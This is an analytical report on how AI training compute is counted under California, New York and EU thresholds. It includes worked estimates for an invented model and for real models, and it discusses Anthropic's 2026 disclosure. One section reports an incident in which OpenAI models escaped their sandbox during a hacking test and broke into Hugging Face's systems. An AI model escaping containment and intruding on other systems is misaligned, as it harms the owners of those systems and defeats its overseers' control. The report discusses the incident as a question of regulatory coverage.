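Most models are so far from a threshold that every way of counting gives the same answer. The results differ for models just below a threshold, such as the invented model here.

### One invented model under every rule

Suppose a developer pre-trains a reasoning model with 200 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens. During reinforcement learning, the model generates 37.5 trillion tokens of rollouts. Simple programs score the rollouts, and the developer uses a third of the tokens to update the model's weights.

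The developer also has a larger model with 500 billion active parameters, which it trained earlier on 100 trillion tokens. It uses this model to generate 15 trillion tokens of private text and mixes the best of them into the smaller model's pre-training data. It also uses the larger model as a teacher, which calculates probabilities for 5 trillion of the tokens that the smaller model trains on.

| Computing | FLOP | Running total | Running total divided by ten, for the EU line | Who would stop counting here |
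|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^24 | Heim and Koessler's 2024 proposal |
| Reinforcement learning updates | 1.5 × 10^25 | 7.5 × 10^25 | 7.5 × 10^24 | California and New York on the narrowest reading |
| Rollouts | 1.5 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^24 | California and New York on the likeliest reading |
| Private synthetic data | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^26 | 1.05 × 10^25 | California and New York on a broader reading |
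| Running the teacher | 0.5 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 | The Commission guidelines, and the two states on the broadest reading |
| Training the teacher | 3 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^25 | No law in force, but Casper and colleagues would count it |

The California and New York definitions name reinforcement learning, so the total under state law is at least 7.5 × 10^25 operations and probably 9 × 10^25, both below the 10^26 threshold. Counting the private text puts the total over the threshold. Without the private text, counting the compute used to run the teacher would raise the total to only 9.5 × 10^25.

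The model's status in both states therefore depends on whether computing "for the original training run" includes the computing used to generate some of that run's data. The narrower reading, which excludes it, is slightly better for pre-training data, so the model is more likely not to be a frontier model. If the developer had used the same text for fine-tuning, it would more likely be one. A cautious developer would assume that the law covers the model, since an unnecessary transparency report costs little compared with a penalty of up to $1 million.

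The JRC study's test gives about 8 × 10^25, because it leaves out discarded rollouts and reusable data. Under New York's repealed distillation provision, the smaller model would have been a frontier model because of its teacher model, regardless of its own compute total.

#### The gap is smaller than the error

Counting the private text raises the total by 17%, from 9 × 10^25 to 1.05 × 10^26. This increase is smaller than the 30% error that the European Commission permits, so an honest estimate could fall on either side of the threshold whether or not the private text is counted.

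The choice of estimation method can matter as much as the choice of counting rule. The hardware and architecture methods differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, which is enough to raise an estimate of 7.5 × 10^25 to 1.05 × 10^26. A developer that counted only pre-training and updates, using the method with the higher result, could therefore get the same total as one that also counted rollouts and synthetic data using the other method. California has no official margin of error, so an attorney general who sued over this model would have to win arguments about both chip utilisation and the meaning of "run".

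#### The same model at a tenth of the size

The full-size model's pre-training compute alone is six times the European threshold of 10^25, so the choice of counting rule makes no difference in Europe. If every row is divided by ten, the smaller model crosses 10^25 at the same row where the full-size model crosses 10^26.

The legal answer is clearer in Europe because the guidelines cover the first five rows. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the provider must notify the Commission. But a provider whose honest estimate was 10% too low would get 9.9 × 10^24 and would not notify. If the private text had been publicly accessible, the total would be 9.5 × 10^24, also below the threshold.

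For this model, the first five rows total 1.83 times pre-training compute. If other models had the same proportions, the counting rule would change the status only of models pre-trained with 5.5 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in the United States, or 5.5 × 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP in Europe. These ranges widen as later training grows relative to pre-training. Cursor's Composer 2 reportedly took about four times as much compute in total as its base model, and at that ratio the European range would start at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

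### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

Developers rarely publish their totals, so outsiders have mostly had to guess which models are in these bands. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and that some models took considerably less.

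凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) is a Chinese news report on Anthropic's statement that most of this year's Claude models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs. In it, McCandlish says that outsiders generally overestimate both the compute behind Claude and how closely compute tracks progress at the frontier. He says many recent gains came from better algorithms, and that AI systems are doing more of the research into algorithms, so capabilities could improve faster even if training runs hardly grow. McCandlish still described compute as an important foundation of AI development. He judged the information worth publishing despite the competitive disadvantage. Anthropic has also proposed a lower legal threshold.

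It was unclear at first which training stages the statement covered. McCandlish then clarified that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. That rules out the simplest explanation, that Anthropic had counted only pre-training and left out a large amount of later training.

It does not settle the harder cases. McCandlish gave no totals for individual models, and Anthropic does not appear to have published its accounting method. "Including post-training" could mean updates alone or updates and rollouts, and the phrase does not show how the company treats synthetic data or teacher models. If the developer of the invented model stopped counting at the rollouts row, it could truthfully say that the model took under 10^26 FLOP including post-training. The Commission would count another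 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

These details matter little for a model that took "considerably less" compute. A model that took 4 × 10^25 FLOP on Anthropic's count would need another 6 × 10^25 FLOP of uncounted work to cross the threshold, far more than the invented model's synthetic data and teacher took combined.

In California, a model trained with less than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, so McCandlish's statement implies that SB 53 imposes no duties for most of Anthropic's 2026 releases taken individually. The statement is more believable because Anthropic knows its own figures and because the admission is awkward for a company that supported the act. However, no outsider has checked the totals, and whether they are legally correct depends on the undisclosed counting method.

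#### Loss is a different disclosure

On the same day, Anthropic published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a page by its chief science officer with a chart of pre-training loss across its models. OpenAI had published a similar chart in November. Kaplan explains that this loss measures how well a raw pre-trained model compresses text and does not depend on reinforcement learning. McCandlish's figure does include reinforcement learning, so the two disclosures describe different parts of the same training. Nobody can work out a model's FLOP from its loss alone, because better data and algorithms also lower loss.

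*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports OpenAI data in which GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had about the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A rule that counted only the first row of the table would probably give two such models similar compute totals.

#### Which Claude models are over the line?

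McCandlish said "most", so Anthropic's largest models could still be over 10^26. The commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that Mythos and Fable, the company's top models, are over, and that Opus 5.5 probably is too. Nesov thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are probably under, and Opus 5 may be too.

Nesov had previously estimated that Anthropic pre-trained the Opus 4 series with about 3 × 10^26 operations. That corresponds to 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens for each of them. After the statement, Nesov lowered the guess to about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each, or 27 trillion tokens. With the usual formula:

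6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

If that is right, post-training would have to fit within another 2.7 × 10^25 operations for the model to stay under the threshold. These are guesses by a forum commenter who follows the subject closely. One sentence from the company led the commenter to cut an estimate to about a quarter of its earlier value, and to move a whole series of models from above the American threshold to below it.

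Nesov also suggests that Opus 4.8 may have been trained partly by distillation from Mythos 5. If so, like the invented model, it would have a teacher trained with more than 10^26 operations, none of which would count toward Opus 4.8's total.

Anthropic told the academic Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to a note by Mollick that Willison quotes. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger. At $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100 running at half its peak speed, $30 million buys about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is consistent with what Anthropic told Mollick.

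### Estimates for other companies' models

Epoch AI publishes the most widely used outside estimates of training compute. Its figures for the models below mostly date from 2025 or earlier, because public evidence about models from 2026 is scarce. The two DeepSeek figures cover pre-training only. The figure for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B comes from a detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues, and the range for GPT-4.5 is worked out below.

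| Model | Developer | Estimated FLOP | EU line (10^25) | American line (10^26) | Factor needed to reach the next line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | DeepSeek | 3.3 × 10^24 | Under | Under | 3.0 |
| V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 9.7 × 10^24 | Under by 3% | Under | 1.03 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10^25 | Over | Under | 4.8 |
| Doubao-pro | ByteDance | 2.5 × 10^25 | Over | Under | 4.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 3.4 × 10^25 | Over | Under | 2.9 |
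| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 4.06 × 10^25 | Over | Under | 2.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | 5 × 10^25 | Over | Under | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 5 × 10^25 | Over | Under | 2.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 | Over | Probably over | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | Over | Uncertain | – |
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | Over | Over | – |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5 × 10^26 | Over | Over | – |

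The last column shows how much a model's total would have to grow to change its status. Claude Sonnet 4 would need twice its estimated compute to reach 10^26. Even if Epoch AI's figure covered only pre-training, a full count using the invented model's proportions would be 9.2 × 10^25, still just under the threshold. Of the models in the table, only V4-Pro is close enough to a threshold for an ordinary amount of post-training to change its status.

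Epoch AI's estimates vary in reliability. It estimated the compute for Claude 3 Opus (1.6 × 10^25) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3.6 × 10^25) by working backwards from their benchmark scores to the compute such scores normally require. This method gives too high a figure for any company that trains more efficiently than its rivals, as McCandlish believes Anthropic does. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI used the reported cost, which gave a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26. It calls its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative, and given McCandlish's statement, that figure seems more likely to be too high than too low.

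Epoch AI also records a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company did not use a larger or more expensive model in any way to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Companies rarely give a public answer to this question, which is in the last row of the worked table. Given his answer, counting a teacher model's compute would add nothing to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's total.

#### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

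Epoch AI has better evidence about the chips behind GPT-4.5 than about its FLOP. It estimates that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for between 90 and 165 days. At the 15 to 35% of peak speed that Denain and Wu assume for pre-training, the lowest figures give:

(40,000 × 90 × 86,400) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.15 ≈ 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The highest figures give 4.9 × 10^26, and the geometric mean of the lowest and highest estimates is about 1.5 × 10^26. GPT-4.5 is therefore probably over the American threshold, and certainly over the European one if these inputs are even roughly right.

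GPT-5 very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI's decision to concentrate on scaling post-training. The upper estimate for GPT-5 is around 1.5 × 10^26 operations, which is above the American threshold, so outsiders cannot tell whether it counts as a frontier model in California.

Epoch AI's estimate covers only the final training run. If experiments are included, Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's spending on research compute was on track to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. None of the laws counts experiments that contribute only knowledge, so this larger total has no legal effect. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship to take more training compute than GPT-4.5, once the company learned how to use more compute productively in post-training.

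#### Models over 10^26

xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be over 10^26. Extrapolating from the trends of the time, it projected that about 30 notable models would eventually pass that line within its forecast period. A leading company has now said that most of its models from a whole year are under it, so the projection may prove too high. An undated summary on the site of Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Both Grok models are over the American line by so much that pre-training alone would probably take them past it. For Grok 4, pre-training would fall under 10^26 only if later training made up more than four-fifths of the estimate.

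David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, put the leading models higher still. On 30 November 2026, four days before McCandlish's statement, he argued that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would burden smaller developers. He said it was about a hundred times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading frontier models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The article doesn't list the models or explain how the figure was calculated.

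*My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, uses the hardware method to estimate a similar number for Claude Mythos. It assumes that about 200,000 H100s, or an equivalent number of Amazon's Trainium chips, worked for three months at 40% of their peak speed, which gives about 1.3 × 10^27 operations. The calculation uses the chips' 8-bit speed. In 16-bit training, the same chips would have performed about half as many operations. Both totals exceed the American threshold.

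Sacks and McCandlish could both be right. A few of the largest models may have used close to 10^27 operations, while most of the models that companies sell, including some very capable ones, used less than a tenth as much. If so, the compute figure for "leading models" depends heavily on which models the speaker means. Sacks's figure would be a poor guide to the typical Claude model, and McCandlish's to xAI's models or Anthropic's largest.

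#### Chinese models and models built on them

ByteDance's Doubao-pro, at about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, is clearly over the European threshold and under the American one. DeepSeek's V4-Pro is the hardest model in the table to classify. It is under the European threshold if only pre-training counts, and probably over it if the training of its specialist models is included. The Commission lets a provider leave out the specialists' training, so V4-Pro could be over or under the threshold under the actual rule.

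Whether Cursor's models pass a threshold depends more on later training. If a quarter of Composer 2's compute came from its Kimi base, the total exceeds the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP if the base took more than 2.5 × 10^24. For Composer 2.5, with 15% from the base, the base needed to take only 1.5 × 10^24. DeepSeek's V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 to pre-train, about a third of the European threshold. If Moonshot used a similar amount for Kimi K2.5, Composer 2 took about 1.3 × 10^25 and Composer 2.5 about 2.2 × 10^25. Both would then be over the European threshold, but neither would be if only pre-training counted. Both would be well under 10^26.

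### What a model under the line escapes

In California, a developer does not have to publish a transparency report when it releases a model under 10^26, or report critical safety incidents involving that model. A large developer's safety framework does not have to cover the model either, because the framework applies to the developer's frontier models, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. The duty to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models also applies to frontier models.

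An earlier version of SB 53 covered foundation models under the compute threshold. According to the California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed these models to meet objections, and struck out a power for the attorney general to make certain adjustments by regulation. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency set new compute figures from January 2027 (ETO AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*).

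A company with a model under the threshold still has duties under the act if any of its other models is over it. The developer of the invented model has a teacher trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, so it is a frontier developer even if the smaller model is under the threshold. It must meet its duties for the teacher, and the act's whistleblower protections apply to its staff. Anthropic is probably in the same position, with a few models over the threshold and many under it. A company whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train has no duties under the act, even if that model is better than its rivals' frontier models.

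*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about the risks of advanced AI so that legislators can write better laws later. The gap matters most for this purpose, because if the strongest models for a given task are under the 10^26 threshold, the state collects no evidence about them unless a developer volunteers it.

New York's law is much the same. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours only for frontier models, but a large frontier developer must still keep its disclosure statement on file because that duty applies to the company. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that both states' laws place duties only on model developers, whereas SB 1047 would also have covered cloud providers and auditors. So if a model is under the threshold, these laws don't make anyone else in the supply chain responsible for it. Ordinary laws, such as those on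 fraud, hacking and liability for damage, apply to models of any size.

California may soon rely less on the compute threshold. In November 2026, a state report recommended baseline safety standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout development and a power to order emergency shutdowns, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law.

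#### The Hugging Face incident

McCandlish used an incident from July 2026 as an example of what a threshold of 10^26 can miss. During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a different reason why the act did not apply. California requires reports only of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) also reports that the state found the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

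Both explanations could hold at once. If the models took less than 10^26 FLOP, the act would not have required a report even if the incident had been serious enough. If they took more, only the definition of a reportable incident kept the act from requiring one. OpenAI's totals are not public, and McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic does not have other developers' training data. A lower compute threshold alone would not have made OpenAI report the break-in, because the definition would still have excluded it, so the example is a better argument for changing that definition than for changing how compute is counted.

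#### What the EU adds

In Europe, a provider whose model is under 10^25 does not have to notify the Commission, evaluate the model for systemic risks, report serious incidents or meet the security requirements. If the model is general-purpose, the provider still needs technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

The AI Act exempts a provider from the documentation duty if it releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its parameters, unless the model poses systemic risk. Officials would want that documentation to check whether an open model with a declared total of 9.7 × 10^24 operations was under the threshold. The provider could answer that it has no documentation to hand over because the model is under the threshold.

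The main difference from the American laws is that the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act requires it to consider compute alongside the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

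This would let the Commission reach the one-tenth-size version of the invented model if it performed as well as the most advanced models, whichever rows its provider counted and even if the total was only 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

The Commission's power to designate a model takes effect late, however, because benchmark results and user numbers exist only after training or release. Until the Commission gathers evidence and decides, the provider may in practice have only the ordinary duties. Designation also takes staff time for each model, which the presumption does not. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

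The December disclosure matters much less for Anthropic under the European threshold than under California's. A Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is at five times the European threshold of 10^25, so its provider has all the systemic-risk duties without any designation. The same model is at half of California's threshold, and the California act requires no transparency report for it.

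## Which counting rule would work best?

The best available counting rule is close to the one the European Commission already uses. It includes nearly all the compute that a developer used to adjust a released model's parameters or to generate its private training data, and leaves out experiments and the training of teacher models. But the level of the threshold and the kind of company it applies to matter more than the counting rule. If a law covered very large developers as companies and set a fairly low compute threshold, regulators would rarely need an exact total.

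LawAI, a legal research institute, advised California's expert group on frontier AI to choose a definition that tracks risk, resists circumvention, is clear and can be changed. Applied to a counting rule, these criteria become four questions: can a developer measure the total, can it lower the total without making a weaker model, does the total track capability, and whom does the rule burden? The table answers them for each proposal and gives totals for the invented reasoning model that took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to pre-train.

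| Rule | Invented model's total (FLOP) | Can the developer measure it? | Easiest way to lower it | Does it follow capability? | Main burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 6 × 10^25 | Yes, in advance | Use more reinforcement learning | Badly for reasoning models | Companies that pre-train large models |
| Frontier Model Forum | 7.5 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Get data from separately trained models | Partly | Light: one variant per base model every six months |
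| Fine-tuning above 15% | 7.5 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^25 | Yes, with token counts | Stop at 14% | Partly | Light |
| JRC study | About 8 × 10^25 | Yes, with token counts | Use reusable synthetic data | Partly | Moderate |
| Commission guidelines | 1.1 × 10^26 | Not exactly for purchased data | Distil from a teacher | Fairly well, except for distilled models | Moderate |
| Everything the project used | Over 4.1 × 10^26 | Only after the project ends | Assign work to another project | Well for teachers, badly for failed experiments | Heaviest on companies that invent methods |
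| Operations weighted by effect | No agreed figure | No | Use methods that have no weight yet | Best in theory | Depends on the weights |

### Counting pre-training only

Heim and Koessler gave three reasons in 2024 for leaving post-training out of the count. Scaling laws describe how performance changes with pre-training compute, so there was no evidence about what a combined total would predict. Fine-tuning also used very little compute. And developers fine-tune the same base model many times, often at other companies, so someone would have to recalculate the total each time.

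They knew that post-training worked, and they cite estimates that it can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. But counting post-training compute would add only 1% to the total, which would not reflect a gain of that size, so they saw little point in counting it.

The argument about size no longer holds. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training, and Cursor reportedly used three times as much compute on Composer 2 as its base model took. The argument about evidence is also weaker, because it now applies to pre-training compute as well. In OpenAI's data, GPT-4o and o3 have about the same pre-training loss but very different capability scores. Remeasuring compute is still a burden for companies that fine-tune other people's models, but a minimum such as the Commission's one-third rule exempts most of them.

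Heim and Koessler were right that adding up operations does not capture what post-training achieves. Counting all the extra training for OpenAI's o1 would probably have raised its total by less than a tenth, far too little to reflect how much the model improved. The better reason to count reinforcement learning is to stop developers from moving compute into it. If only pre-training counts, a developer with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP can put 9 × 10^25 into pre-training and the rest into reinforcement learning, stay under the American threshold, and probably get a better model than it would have from pre-training alone.

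The pre-training rule is still the easiest to apply. A developer knows the count before training starts, and an official can check it from two numbers.

### The industry's guidance

In a May 2024 brief, published a few months before the first reasoning models came out, the Frontier Model Forum recommends counting every operation equally. If a developer combines several models and then trains the result as a whole, the Forum would include the compute used to train each of them.

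The Forum would leave out recomputation and discarded versions of a model. It would also treat models as separate if nobody has trained them together, such as a chatbot and the filter that screens its answers. By that rule, a teacher model's training would not count toward its student's total. The Forum does not mention rollouts, synthetic data or distillation, so the table gives a range for the invented model's total.

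The Forum also recommends that a developer with several models over the threshold, all made from one base, report only the best one in each six-month period. This avoids a lot of repeated testing. But the developer decides what "best" means, and a variant that is mediocre overall might be the most dangerous at hacking.

Casper and colleagues object that the Forum represents the companies the rules would bind, and that its exclusions would let them leave large parts of development out of the count. They have an interest too, since one of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules and funds the other two. Their criticism is strongest on separately trained models, because excluding these removes a teacher trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP from the invented model's total. It is weakest on recomputation, because counting the extra operations would only penalise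 companies with less memory.

### Counting fine-tuning above 15%

Pistillo and Villalobos propose a middle position, which is to count fine-tuning toward the American threshold once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They found that fine-tuning raised a language model's general performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, only once it reached 14.4% of the original compute. Below that, they think it mostly adapts abilities the model already has, although it can help a great deal with a narrow task such as mathematics.

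A fixed cut-off gives developers a reason to stop just short of it. Suppose the cut-off is 15%, and a developer pre-trains a model with 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP and fine-tunes it with 1.3 × 10^25, or 14.8% of the original compute. The total is 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP, but only 8.8 × 10^25 counts. This problem is limited, because the rule never leaves out more than 15% of the original compute, and good-faith estimates are often off by more than that.

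A bigger problem is that the evidence behind the figure comes from fine-tuning done before reasoning models. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning would count because it used 20% of pre-training compute, but o1's used under 10% and would not, although it brought a much larger gain than 2%. DeepSeek's distillation into Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter model is an even clearer case, since it took less than 0.1% of the original compute if Alibaba had pre-trained that model on 10 trillion tokens.

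So 15% is a reasonable cut-off for sparing developers some bookkeeping, but it is a poor guide to when post-training starts to matter.

### Counting by default

Erben and colleagues presume the opposite, that compute contributing directly to updates of a deployed model's parameters counts unless a stated criterion excludes it. In doubtful cases, they apply a two-part test of whether parameters are updated directly and whether the training inputs are tied to the model's current state.

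The main advantage of this approach is that it can cover methods nobody has invented yet. With a closed list such as "pre-training and fine-tuning", a new technique is exempt until someone amends the list. Such a list could go out of date quickly. Erben and colleagues write that their own recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier. They also write that they had to rely on limited data and informal conversations with AI companies' staff.

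The test works less well on data because it excludes reusable synthetic data, so a developer could lower its compute total by replacing some reinforcement learning with a large set of stored solutions. The Commission closed most of that gap by counting the compute used to generate private synthetic data.

The study's 20% allowance for operations that a developer need not track in detail could also let a developer report compute below the American threshold when its true total is above it. A developer that uses 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning has a total of 1.03 × 10^26. Reinforcement learning is 19% of that, so the developer could leave it out and report only 8.3 × 10^25. Under the 15% rule the same reinforcement learning would count, because it is 24% of the original compute. A regulator could still let the developer skip detailed records but require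 it to add a rough upper estimate to its total.

### Counting everything the project used

Casper and colleagues would count all the compute a developer uses to make a model, including work that a narrower rule might miss. For example, they would count operations that are unnecessary in theory, such as the many multiplications by zero that occur when a developer randomly switches off parts of a network during training. They would also count the compute used to train candidate models that a developer rejects before releasing the best one.

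They would exempt open resources that a developer gets free from others, and work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing child abuse images from training data or testing a model for threats to national security. Without the second exemption, a developer close to the threshold would have a reason to do less safety work.

The strongest objection is to counting experiments. Based on the spending shares that Epoch AI found for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, a full count could be roughly four to ten times as high as a count of the final runs, though this is an upper limit because much of the spending went on other projects. A threshold of 10^26 on a full count could therefore be as strict as one of 1 × 10^25 to 2.3 × 10^25 on final runs alone. It would also be stricter for companies that invent methods than for those that copy them.

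A developer also cannot predict how many of its experiments will fail, so it could not work out before training whether the law would apply to it.

Casper and colleagues can answer part of this. They accept reasonable estimates, admit that basic research shared by several models will always be a grey area, and would rely on itemised reports to reveal such cases. The reports are their best idea, and would improve any of the other rules too. If pre-training, rollouts, synthetic data and the teacher model were listed separately, an official could apply whichever rule the law adopted and see what total another rule would have given.

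The exemption for safety work is less useful. Developers often train a model to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests in the same reinforcement learning run, so they would have to divide the compute arbitrarily. Training a model to refuse requests also usually takes little compute. The Commission's approach, which counts all training that updates parameters and excludes purely diagnostic safety tests, gives developers less to argue about.

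### Weighting operations by their effect

The rules so far treat an operation in pre-training as equal to one in reinforcement learning. In its October 2025 essay with contributors to Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI argues that this is a mistake. If OpenAI had used o1's extra compute to continue pre-training GPT-4o, performance would have barely changed. Using that compute for reasoning training helped raise the score on the hardest questions in a mathematics benchmark from 50% to 95%, although o1 also spends longer on each answer.

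One response would be to give each kind of compute a weight, but Epoch AI does not propose any, and they would be difficult to set. If reinforcement learning that takes 10% of pre-training compute improves a model as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training would, each reinforcement learning operation would need a weight of 90, because 1 + 0.1 × 90 = 10. Cursor's Composer 2 had three times as much later training as pre-training, so with that weight its total would be 271 times the compute of its base. If the base took as much as DeepSeek's V3, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the weighted total would be 8.9 × 10^26 FLOP, well above Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

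That result makes no sense for a specialised coding model. Each extra operation probably adds less than the one before, so no single weight can be right at every scale. The weight would also depend on the quality of the base model and the reward model, and researchers know little about how these interact. A regulator would have to revise its weights whenever a method improved, using data that only the developers have.

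Heim and Koessler discuss effective compute, which adjusts the total for improvements in algorithms. They consider it a better proxy for risk than raw compute but much harder to measure. For now, an unweighted total with a well-chosen threshold is more practical.

### Moving the threshold instead

A legislature that wants its law to cover different models can change the threshold instead of the counting rule, and this usually has a larger effect. Based on the estimates by Epoch AI and others in the table of existing models, lowering the American threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would bring at least six of the twelve models into the definition, including GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Changing the counting rule would plausibly change the status of only one, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and only in Europe.

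The counting rule still matters even if the threshold moves. Suppose one model takes 6 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and 6 × 10^24 of later training, while another takes 2 × 10^25 of pre-training and 6 × 10^25 of later training. The second has the higher total, but a legislature that counted only pre-training would have to set the threshold below 2 × 10^25 to cover it, which would also cover GPT-4, a model from 2023.

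#### Up or down?

Erben and colleagues proposed raising the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. They think a compute threshold works best when it covers the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because better algorithms make it hard to tie a threshold to a fixed level of capability. The 10^25 threshold suited that aim when the AI Act was new. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above it at the end of 2024. As companies train more large models, a fixed threshold covers more of them, including many no longer near the frontier.

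There is an equally good argument for lowering the threshold. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance every nine months, they have done so about four times since President Biden's order set the threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023. A developer could now match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP at that time using roughly 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the current European threshold.

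The two arguments have different purposes. A government that worries about a fixed danger, such as a model that can help make a biological weapon, should lower the threshold as algorithms improve, because the danger does not shrink when stronger models appear. A government that wants to study the newest and least understood models should raise it as training runs grow. Heim and Koessler add other reasons to raise it, such as research showing that models just above the threshold are harmless. None of the laws makes clear which purpose its threshold serves.

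Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which weakens the case for raising the European threshold. If the threshold were 10^26, those models would lose the automatic presumption of systemic risk, including some that had advanced the frontier.

#### Anthropic's proposal and Sacks's objection

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, calling the bill's threshold of 10^26 FLOP "an acceptable starting point" but warning that it might miss some powerful models. Nine months later, in its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed federal duties for developers of models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train. The duties would apply only to developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

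In October Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress that it says represents the framework, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). David Sacks, the former Trump adviser, wrote that the draft "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In November he argued that large laboratories could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small firms, EconoTimes reported. A year earlier he had accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators, according to Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025).

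Sacks is right that small companies can reach 10^25 FLOP. At $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100 running at half its peak speed, that much compute costs about $11 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. But most of his objection does not hold under the size test, because a start-up with $30 million in revenue and a $100 million research budget would not be covered however much compute it used.

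The objection is harder to answer over the long run. Anthropic would adjust the revenue threshold for inflation, but AI revenue is growing much faster than prices. A successful coding-tool company that earns $600 million and uses more than 10^25 operations to post-train an open model would be covered, even if it never pre-trained a model. That is a flaw only if such a company's models aren't dangerous. Anthropic proposes that an agency review the criteria at least once a year.

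A law with a lower threshold is not necessarily stricter. Under the draft bill, the Commerce Department could block a model's release only by persuading a federal judge that the model threatened catastrophic harm. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than a rival federal bill, the FRONTIER Act.

### Rules for companies

The size test also makes the counting rule almost irrelevant to whether the law covers a company. A company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research could pay for a 10^25 FLOP run with about 1% of its budget. It has very probably trained a model so far above that threshold that every counting rule, including pre-training only, would give the same answer. The counting rule matters more often at the current American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which is closer to what many large developers' models use.

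Anthropic would also require each covered developer to publish a risk report every six months on all the models it offers to the public and any riskier ones it uses internally. The report would cover a student model distilled from the developer's own large teacher, whatever the student's compute total. This closes the distillation loophole for developers that distil their own models, without adding the teacher's compute to the student's. It would still be unclear which models need their own documents, and Anthropic's framework has no rule for adding up a model's FLOP.

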